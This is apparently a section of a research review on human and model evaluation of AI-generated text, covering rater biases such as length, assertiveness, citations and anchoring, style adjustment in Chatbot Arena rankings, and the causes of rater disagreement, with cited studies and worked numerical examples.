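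The experts also wanted different things from a report. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose two leading specialists agree on every score, giving system A 8 for coverage and 5 for citations, and system B 6 for coverage and 8 for citations. The one who gives coverage 70% of the weight and citations 30% prefers A by 7.1 to 6.6, while the one who reverses those weights prefers B by 7.4 to 5.9.

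Raters with more expertise do not necessarily produce a more useful ranking. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for checking detailed content and near-experts for predicting what general users will think, because specialists may have concerns that those users don't share. The advice is sensible, but their data can't show whether the two groups would rank the systems differently, because they never judged the same reports.

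## Cognitive biases that favour one system over another

Raters can be swayed by features unrelated to the quality they are judging, such as a confident tone or the side of the screen on which a text appears. Psychologists call this kind of systematic influence a cognitive bias, and expertise only partly protects against it. Many biases, like a rater's severity, affect all systems about equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but those that help one system more than another can distort the comparison.

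### When a bias changes the ranking

For two systems, A and B, the gap that raters perceive is roughly:

apparent gap = true quality gap + bias strength × difference in the irrelevant trait

The apparent gap between systems A and B is the true gap in quality plus the bias strength times the difference in the trait that raters favour. Each gap or difference is A's value minus B's, and the bias strength is the number of points raters add for each extra unit of the trait. Suppose A is better by 0.2 points, B is more assertive by 0.5 units, and raters add 0.6 points per unit of assertiveness. The apparent gap is 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.1, so B appears better by 0.1 points.

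If the two systems were equally assertive, raters could trust confident prose far too much and still rank them correctly. If A were better by 0.5 instead of 0.2, B's assertive tone would narrow A's lead but not reverse it. Biases are therefore most likely to produce a wrong ranking near the top, where the real gaps are often small.

Adding raters with the same bias would still leave B ahead by 0.1, because the gap depends on the average bias strength in the pool. If half the raters didn't care about tone, the average would fall to 0.3 and A would lead by 0.05.

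### Assertiveness

People tend to take a confident statement as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether this tendency hides errors from raters. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to use one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; authoritative and persuasive; simply worded, as if for a child; or full of long words and technical terms. A baseline set had no style instruction.

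Separate groups of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 texts, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were, giving about 7,200 ratings in total. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of texts, excluding refusals to answer, in which each group found a factual error or an inconsistency. An inconsistency means that the text misrepresented something in the request, such as the article it was summarizing.

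| Style instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

If the cautious, baseline and assertive texts came from three competing systems, the crowd would rank the assertive system first for factual accuracy and the cautious one last. The researchers would reverse that order.

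The researchers' half of this reversal rests on weak evidence. The 300 texts were spread over five styles, so 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent about 14 and 6 texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The crowd's half rests on more texts and is hard to explain except by tone. The crowd found more errors in the cautious texts even though these tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims.

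Complex language had a weaker effect. Crowd raters marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex texts. But they missed repetition that the researchers caught, in both the complex texts (3.2% against 15.2%) and the assertive ones (1.2% against 10.5%).

Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They suspect that training on human preferences raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. Across all the texts, assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may also sound confident.

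Telling raters to be careful is apparently not enough, since the instructions had already asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or collecting several ratings and combining them carefully. Training looks more promising against a bias that most raters share.

### Length and polish

A long answer looks like the product of more work, and a fluent one is easier to read. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared the influence of length and fluency with that of factual accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, which they treated as 12 systems. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of English learners. Each kind of answer was written in about 100 words and again in about 50.

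The raters were 377 American crowd workers and 20 experts, who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. These are five of the 12 versions:

| Version | Crowd | Experts |
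|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd ranked all six long versions above all six short ones, whatever errors they contained. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. By the crowd's ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, whereas by the experts' ratings the correct one would win about 69% of the time. The crowd also rated answers with bad grammar about the same as those with major factual errors, while the experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical but accurate answers.

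The experts judged only 200 pairs, about 33 per version, so their ratings are imprecise. A 100-word answer may also be more useful than a 50-word one if both are correct, but preferring the longer answer is much harder to defend when half of it is bad advice.

Chatbot users also tend to prefer longer answers, though less strongly when they ask only for a fact. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots that can search the web. It added the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model and found a coefficient of 0.334, so between equally strong systems, an answer one unit longer on the paper's normalized scale would win about 58% of the time. For questions that asked only for a fact, the coefficient was 0.156, a win rate of about 54%. In Hosking's data, longer texts scored better until they became repetitive.

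LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, also cites *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Chen and colleagues, among studies suggesting that people favor "pretty" and detailed responses. (LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used this as a reason to adjust its rankings for style.)

Researchers can reduce the effect of length by giving all systems the same word limit. But choosing how much to write is part of writing well, and a limit hides which systems can do it.

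### Apparent authority

Links and references make an answer look well researched, whether or not they support it. In Miroyan's data, answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check each cited page against the claim it was cited for. Citing irrelevant pages was associated with almost as large an advantage (a coefficient of 0.273) as citing pages that supported the claim (0.285).

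The obvious explanation is that most voters count the links without opening them, but these correlations come from ordinary votes rather than an experiment, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Voters also didn't simply favour prestigious sources, since answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often and answers that cited community blogs or social media won slightly more often. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question is about current events.

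The number of citations may matter more than their appearance. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes from the same project, Arena found that giving all the chatbots the same citation style hardly changed the ranking. Researchers who care about sourcing could show raters the cited passage beside the claim, so that checking it takes seconds.

### When one quality colors another

Even when raters score accuracy and fluency separately, their general impression of a text can affect both scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to process. Raters could therefore give a fluent system higher scores for accuracy as well as fluency.

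Hosking and colleagues came across this effect while checking whether their raters were paying attention. They sometimes showed raters a text written for a different request from the one on the screen. The swap made the text irrelevant but didn't make its facts any less correct, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the swapped texts. They didn't report more repetition, perhaps because repetition is easy to see.

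Wu and Aji's results also suggest a halo effect. When they asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated the long correct answers at 1056 and the short correct ones at 963, although neither had factual errors. The experts' gap was wider, at 1180 to 1040. Some raters may have taken "accuracy" to include completeness, but the definition covered only factual correctness and logical consistency.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single facts and checking each one, so that the text's overall style has less influence. This is slow, and many researchers don't do it. Nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals relied on rating scales to assess whether a model's answers were correct and complete. An easier precaution is to have different people judge accuracy and style, although the accuracy raters will still see the style.

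### Anchoring on an earlier value

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh tested this with 77 crowd workers in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020). The workers read 50 short Reddit conversations, each with replies from three chatbots, and scored the replies for readability and coherence using any numbers they liked. Forty-one of the workers also saw a human reply to each conversation, labeled with a score of 100 on both criteria. Some workers in each group scored both criteria on one screen, and the others scored them one at a time.

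The anchor raised the average score from 58.9 to 72.9 when both criteria were on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they were on separate screens. It also made the raters more consistent with each other in three of the four comparisons. The largest change was for coherence on separate screens, where the intraclass correlation (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Raters in a study with an anchor could therefore agree closely partly because they had all seen the same number.

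Part of the effect may not be bias, because workers without an example had to invent their own scale, while those given the labeled reply could see what score a good answer should get. Santhanam and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether the number or the human reply caused the effect.

The study didn't compare the rankings of the three chatbots with and without the anchor, a sample reply shown to raters. The order could change if raters see the anchor with only one system's texts, or if the anchor resembles one system's style. The remedy is to show the same anchor, or none, for every system.

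An AI system's suggestion can be a much stronger anchor. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers, most of whom labeled the themes in excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them. Five people labeled each excerpt, and the majority decided its final labels.

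Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who had them felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against the human labels using F1, a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. A study that gave its raters only GPT-4's suggestions would probably have found a large lead for GPT-4, even though the two models differed by only 0.03 against the unaided labels.

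Some suggestions may have been good and reminded people of themes they had overlooked. The task was also labeling, not comparing generated texts. But suggestions could have a similar effect in a comparison where a model marks likely errors for raters to confirm, which would favour systems whose mistakes the model tends to miss. Raters could make their own judgment before seeing the suggestion, and a sample of unaided ratings would show how much the suggestions change the ratings.

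### Presentation order

When two texts seem equally good, raters may favor the one they read first or the one they read last. If raters choose the first text in 55% of such cases, and system B's text comes first 80% of the time, B will win 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 53% of its comparisons with an equally good rival. Over a few thousand votes, that would look like a real lead. If each system comes first half the time, the effects cancel and B wins 50%.

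The direction of order bias is hard to predict. Wu and Aji report that their experts leaned toward the second answer. They call the crowd workers almost unbiased in the introduction, but describe a clear preference for the first answer in the analysis. Balancing the order works whichever position has the advantage.

Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to shuffle which system appears under which label. Otherwise raters may work out that "Model A" is always the same system and judge it by its reputation instead of its text.

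An established public ranking can acquire new order effects. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single chatbot into comparisons between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the votes showed a bias toward the answer on the left and another toward models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model.

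Swapping the left and right answers would not have removed the advantage for models from the same company, because that advantage comes from what the voter has already read. It is also less clearly a bias, since a voter halfway through a conversation may have good reason to want the next answer to match the previous ones. However, that preference is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

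### Question wording

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) gives the example "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which assumes that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare in fluency.

Raters may also guess which system the researchers built and favour it to please them. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 human-computer interaction experiment by Dell and colleagues, in which people who knew which of two designs was the interviewer's were more likely to say they preferred it, even when it was worse. In a text-generation study, the clue could be subtle. The instructions might use sample sentences that resemble the output of the researchers' own system, because the researchers have been reading that output for months.

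Schoch and colleagues' examples from text generation are hypothetical, partly because researchers rarely publish the questions they ask raters. Only eight of the 51 human-rater studies that Schoch and colleagues examined reported the exact wording. They mainly recommend that researchers publish this wording, along with the instructions and definitions.

Hosking and colleagues' data contain a real case where the preceding questions may have changed a ranking. One group of crowd workers gave texts an overall score from 1 to 5 without further guidance, while another group first checked them for ten types of error. These are the average scores:

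| Source of the texts | Score only | Score after checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts from the datasets | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon led by 0.03 without the checklist and trailed MPT by 0.11 with it. The reference texts fell from third place to last. The checklist probably made raters notice faults that were more common in Falcon's texts. For example, raters found irrelevant material in 6.9% of Falcon's texts and 2.2% of MPT's. Hosking and colleagues confirmed that overall scores followed the error marks more closely after the checklist. But the two groups of raters were different people and the gaps are small, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

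The checklist makes raters notice errors they would have missed, but it also influences which errors they consider important, so neither column can be treated as the unbiased one. Researchers who can't decide between two wordings could give each to a random half of the raters and see whether the system rankings differ.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use language models instead of people to judge texts. Much of the recent research on bias is about these models, which have biases of their own. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists, among others, preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that such judges put style before factual accuracy and safety. *SciStyleBench*, a test introduced in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), presents the same scientific idea in different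 styles to see whether the judge's verdict changes.

This evidence is about models, and a remedy that works for them may not work for people. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones overall, by 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the correct answers higher, by 1158 to 993. Crowd workers also rated the long answers with errors higher overall, but they still did so when asked only about accuracy, by 1036 to 963.

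### When is style part of quality?

Whether a preference for some style is a bias depends on what the study is meant to measure. A confident tone doesn't make a text more accurate, so it shouldn't affect accuracy ratings. But Hosking's quality raters scored how happy they would be to receive the text as a user, and someone who dislikes hedging could fairly take tone into account.

The votes in Miroyan's study suggest that how much people favour longer answers depends on the question. Length affected votes less than half as much on questions about a single fact, where a long answer is often a nuisance, as it did overall. The effect of tone also depends on the request. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and suggested that many of those users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke.

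One reasonable test of bias is whether raters would keep their preference if they knew what they were rewarding. A rater who likes a cheerful answer probably would, but one who chose an answer for its citations would probably reconsider after finding that the cited pages were irrelevant.

Another test is to measure how well people do when they use the text. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu even though they were faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. They also note that appearance affects users less as they gain experience. A rater who votes once on a new answer may therefore give style more weight than a regular user would. But usage studies are expensive, and they don't suit texts that people read for pleasure.

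Many studies ask raters to judge "overall quality", a vague criterion that leaves each rater to decide how much style should count.

### Adjusting public rankings for style

Public chatbot rankings can't control how long or how cheerful the answers are, so their operators try to correct for style afterwards. In 2024, LMSYS added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ × style difference)))

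Here s_A and s_B are the systems' strengths, and γ (gamma) corresponds to the bias strength in the earlier formula. Software estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes, which is possible because the same two systems differ more in style on some questions than on others. If A does better against B when A's answer is unusually long, the model attributes the extra success to length instead of to A's strength.

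LMSYS measured length as the difference between the two answers' token counts (tokens are words or pieces of words) divided by their sum, and then normalized the result. The difference between 20 and 40 tokens therefore counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. The statistical model also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031.

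Adjusting for length and formatting moved some chatbots a long way in the LMSYS ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and the leader stayed the same. The results also depended on which features LMSYS chose to adjust for. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th without adjustment, 14th after adjusting for length alone, 8th after adjusting for formatting alone, and 10th after adjusting for both.

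In 2025, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the traits it adjusts for. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. The adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, which has a drier tone. The Llama version had already caused a dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version to optimize for human preference. Developers can evidently increase the traits that voters favor, so the difference in the formula's last term may be deliberate.

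The adjustment has a serious weakness, which LMSYS acknowledges, because style and substance often go together. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right. The statistical model can't separate these effects, so votes that the chatbot earned by being correct may be attributed to length. An adjusted ranking therefore estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same measured style, which is different from ranking them by substance alone. It still includes the effect of voters' shared preferences for anything that nobody has measured.

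## Ambiguous criteria, ambiguous texts and differences in taste

Careful raters can prefer different systems even without any cognitive bias. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for you. If one chatbot replies with a short list of benefits and another writes a longer answer that warns people with high blood pressure, two raters may disagree about which answer is more helpful.

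Two raters could disagree about which answer is more helpful for at least four reasons. Perhaps nobody defined "helpful", so one rater looked for a complete answer and the other for a quick one. Perhaps the question has several readings, and one rater pictured a healthy person asking it while the other pictured a heart patient. The raters may agree on both points but have different tastes, with one preferring short answers and the other long ones. Or one of them may have been careless and missed a warning in an answer.

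Disagreements often have more than one of these causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into data, task and rater factors, and notes that an ambiguous text can lead raters with different backgrounds to disagree.

The four causes affect a ranking differently. Carelessness is mostly noise, while taste and private definitions of "helpful" contribute to the rater-by-system interaction. Ambiguous questions can add to either. If both chatbots sometimes write for healthy people and sometimes for patients, the raters' guesses about the user mostly add noise. If one chatbot always writes for healthy people, a rater who tends to assume the user is a patient will consistently mark it down.

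### Telling the causes apart

All four causes look the same in a table of scores. Researchers can learn more about the cause by asking the same rater again later, collecting written reasons, or giving clearer instructions.

| Cause | Same rater, asked again later | Written reasons | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined criterion | Usually the same judgment | Raters describe different qualities | A definition |
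| Several readings | Same judgment, or wavering | Raters describe different users or meanings | More context |
| Taste | Usually the same judgment | Raters notice the same features but value them differently | Nothing, if the taste is reasonable |
| Carelessness | Often a different judgment | The reason doesn't fit the text | A second look |

Repeat ratings can show roughly how much of a disagreement is noise. Suppose one person scores the same texts twice, some weeks apart, and the average squared difference between the two scores is 1, while the same measure between two people is 3. Momentary noise affects both comparisons equally, so it accounts for about 1 of the 3, and the other 2 come from lasting differences between the raters. Some of that will come from one rater being stricter than the other. If the goal is to rank systems, it makes more sense to base this calculation on the gap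 between each rater's scores for two systems than on raw scores.

The few available measurements suggest that people disagree with their own earlier scores, but less than they disagree with each other. The translators in the *Contrastive ESA* experiment, for example, stayed closer to their own first scores than to each other's. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a similar pattern for pictures. When people repeated the task five months later, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 between different people.

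Having raters rate the same text twice can't show whether they disagree because of taste or because they define the criterion differently, since a rater who thinks "fluent" means "grammatical" will probably think so both times. Asking raters to explain their ratings in writing may reveal their definitions. If the disagreement disappears once the instructions define the criterion, the missing definition was probably the cause.

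### Reviewing one's own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or did neither. The raters could choose more than one label but had to give a one-sentence reason for each, and they wrote 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the reasons, including their own, without the writers' names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

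In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither", because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. One chose "true", but on review everyone rejected the reason given, including the rater who wrote it, so the choice was almost certainly a mistake. The fourth chose "false" and later rejected their own reason, but two of the others found it acceptable.

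The raters stood by 88.6% of their own reasons for choosing labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if nobody who chose it stood by their reason for it. By that test, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the sentence pairs (about 15%) were errors. Removing what the raters had rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the sentence pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one rater stood by.

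That is a lot of defensible disagreement, although the researchers deliberately chose sentence pairs from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed. The 88.6% is also a generous measure of consistency, because accepting an old reason is easier than reaching the same label again from scratch. But the raters could read everyone else's reasons during the review, so some who changed their minds may have been persuaded rather than careless the first time.

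Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to measure error against two standards. The first, a common standard, was the label whose reasons had won the most approval for that sentence pair. A pair counted as ambiguous if raters had accepted reasons for more than one label. On ambiguous pairs, the odds that a rater's label differed from the common standard were about nine times as high as on other pairs (odds ratio 9.05). In the fitted model, a typical rater's chance of an error rose from about 6% to about 35%.

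The second standard was each rater's own later opinion, so an error meant that a rater rejected their own earlier reason. By this standard the result was reversed, and the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92). Raters often departed from the common answer on these pairs and later saw nothing wrong with their choice.

The ninefold figure partly results from how ambiguity was measured. The measure comes from the same judgments as the common standard, and if raters accept only one label for a pair, few of them are likely to have chosen another. Chew and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as a description of where disagreement occurs, not as a proven cause. They also counted every label twice, under two slightly different definitions of error, which probably makes the first result look more precise than it is.

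They conclude that most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, since the four raters varied greatly in how often they rejected their own reasons. But in another of their models, which separates writing a reason from judging one, nearly all of the variation between people is in the judging (a standard deviation of 1.08, against 0.13 for the writing). That looks like a difference in severity, which needn't affect a ranking. Some raters also accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. This is closer to the kind of interaction that can change a ranking, but there were only 16 combinations of writer and judge, and in four of them raters were judging their own reasons.

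This study did not compare text-generation systems, and choosing among three labels is a much narrower task than judging an essay. Its method therefore applies to such comparisons better than its numbers do. Researchers could ask raters why they preferred a text and check a month later whether the raters still accept that reason. The share of defensible disagreement might well be larger than in this study, because "better written" leaves more room for taste than "follows from the first sentence", but that is an untested guess.

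### Criteria without definitions

Of the four causes, undefined criteria should be the easiest to remove. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from specialist text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. They found 478 evaluations of single criteria, which went by 204 different names, and counted 71 distinct criteria after grouping those that seemed to mean the same thing.

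The same name could also cover different criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability, resemblance to human writing and combinations of these. Two papers that rank systems by fluency may therefore disagree because they measured different things. Readers often couldn't tell which meaning was intended, since 279 of the 478 evaluations came without a definition and 311 without the question that raters had to answer.

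Some questions covered several qualities at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text was. A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has to decide which quality matters more, and raters will decide differently.

The counts of 71 criteria and 15 meanings are rough. When the reviewers tested how well they agreed about which criterion a paper had measured, alpha was between 0.12 and 0.25, and they revised their instructions once more before the final count. Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to information missing from the papers. If specialists with half an hour per paper couldn't work out what a study had measured, its raters may have had trouble too.

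More recent papers still leave out many details of their human evaluations. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues gathered 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences held from 2023 to 2025. They read in full 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged longer generated texts other than translations. Of these, 98% named the qualities that raters judged, but only about half included any guidelines for judging them. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details they looked for.

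Mei and colleagues gave credit for any guidelines, however thin, so good guidelines are presumably rarer. Some authors may have given their raters guidelines without publishing them. If a paper doesn't include its guidelines, readers can't tell whether the raters disagreed about the systems or about what the question meant. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a standard form for researchers to record how they ran a human evaluation.

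### Do more detailed criteria help?

More detailed definitions of a criterion can make raters more consistent. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that people given fuller definitions agreed more with one another, and that their judgments came closer to what the researchers expected. With the most detailed definitions, 94.4% of the judgments matched those expectations.

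Raters can meet the researchers' expectations without judging what readers care about. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, repeat a warning from an older study of violence on television. The researchers in that study worked so hard for agreement that their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification their raters agreed on but few viewers would have accepted.

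*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring texts against detailed criteria with choosing the better of two texts. Fifty-one lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favor. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the answers and was told to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer scored an answer at each level using a rubric, a list of specific points that legal experts had written for that task. On other tasks, the lawyer saw the answers two at a time and chose the better one.

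The simple choices matched the intended order of quality more often:

| Measure | Rubric scores | Simple choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it was for a single judgment. The researchers calculated them after pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task, and each task had only three levels to rank. With about 17 lawyers judging a typical task, even a modest preference for the better answers was usually enough to rank all three levels correctly.

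Some of that lean was probably toward length, because the better answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Twelve lawyers later repeated 300 of their choices, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, so the effect may not all be bias.

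The rubrics may have measured something other than what the instructions varied. When answers of different quality were compared on a single rubric point, they got the same score about three quarters of the time. A different rubric might have done better, and Yang and colleagues note that rubrics, unlike a bare choice, can show why one answer beat another. Still, lawyers using a detailed rubric written by experts didn't always notice differences they could see when they compared the answers directly.

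### Requests with several readings

Users often leave out something the best answer depends on. Malaviya and colleagues had a language model classify 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare chatbots. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, and a request could have more than one label. Only 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?", which could be about electrical equipment or a type of neural network.

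The researchers then tested what happens when raters know more about the user. Language models wrote follow-up questions and answers for each request, such as whether the person asking about coffee had high blood pressure. Raters compared three pairs of chatbots on 100 requests per pair. Some saw only the request, while others also saw the extra context. In a third condition, the chatbots had the context too and wrote new answers. These are the percentages of requests that each chatbot won, with ties making up the rest:

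| Chatbots | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Giving context to the raters alone didn't change the winner in any pair, though it cut Claude's lead from 21 points to 9. GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals only when the chatbots had the context as well. In that case the raters were judging different texts, and the winners may have been better at adapting to a particular user, which is a separate skill. When language models acted as judges, giving context to the judges alone reversed the order in all three pairs, so they would have been a poor guide to how people judged.

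Context also made the human raters agree slightly more. Three people judged each comparison, and without context 66% to 71% of their votes matched the majority. That is very low, since choosing at random between one answer, the other and a tie would average about 63%. Agreement rose to 71% to 75% when the raters had context, and to 74% to 76% when the chatbots had it too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant, so the missing context probably wasn't the main reason these raters disagreed.

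### Differences in taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two large collections of chatbot comparisons. Raters had split over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting splits where every preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these splits and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

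| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous request was for the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. Of two reasonable answers, one described what such a server does and the other displayed a command prompt for input.

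Raters disagreed about length more often than about anything else, even though people prefer longer answers on average. A wordy chatbot's rank can therefore depend on which raters take part.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than three quarters of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. That may be too confident, because three of the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without the raters' own reasons or repeat ratings, and agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of about 0.6). Some of the disagreements they attributed to length may have been mistakes.

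An invented example shows how taste alone can leave a comparison without a clear winner. System A scores 6 for accuracy and 4 for fluency, and system B scores 4.5 and 6. All the raters accept these scores, but they differ in how much weight they give to accuracy, with the rest going to fluency:

| Weight on accuracy | System A | System B | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 4.95 | A, by 0.45 |
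| 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | B, by 0.6 |

If 55% of the raters use the first weight and 45% the second, A wins a majority vote. But the average gap is 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.0225, so B has the higher mean, because the minority who prefer B prefer it more strongly. The vote and the mean give different winners whenever the share of accuracy-minded raters is between 50% and about 57%. If 60% of the recruited raters happened to be accuracy-minded, A would win by either rule.

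The organizers could end the disagreement by telling every rater to weight the two qualities equally. Every rater would then prefer B, by 5.25 to 5.0. If they instead prescribed a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, every rater would prefer A, by 5.2 to 5.1. Clearer guidelines would produce agreement in both cases, but the organizers' choice of weight would determine which system won.

### Disagreement as error or as information

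Some researchers assume that every text has a correct rating, so that when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. These researchers train their raters, have them discuss difficult cases, or keep only the majority's answer. Many statistical models of rater reliability start from the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a translation left out a sentence.

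On the other view, developers can learn from disagreement how different readers respond, and a majority vote discards that information. Amidei and colleagues made a similar argument against training raters to give identical scores. The labeling study offers some support for this view, since people often stood by answers that the common standard counted as errors.

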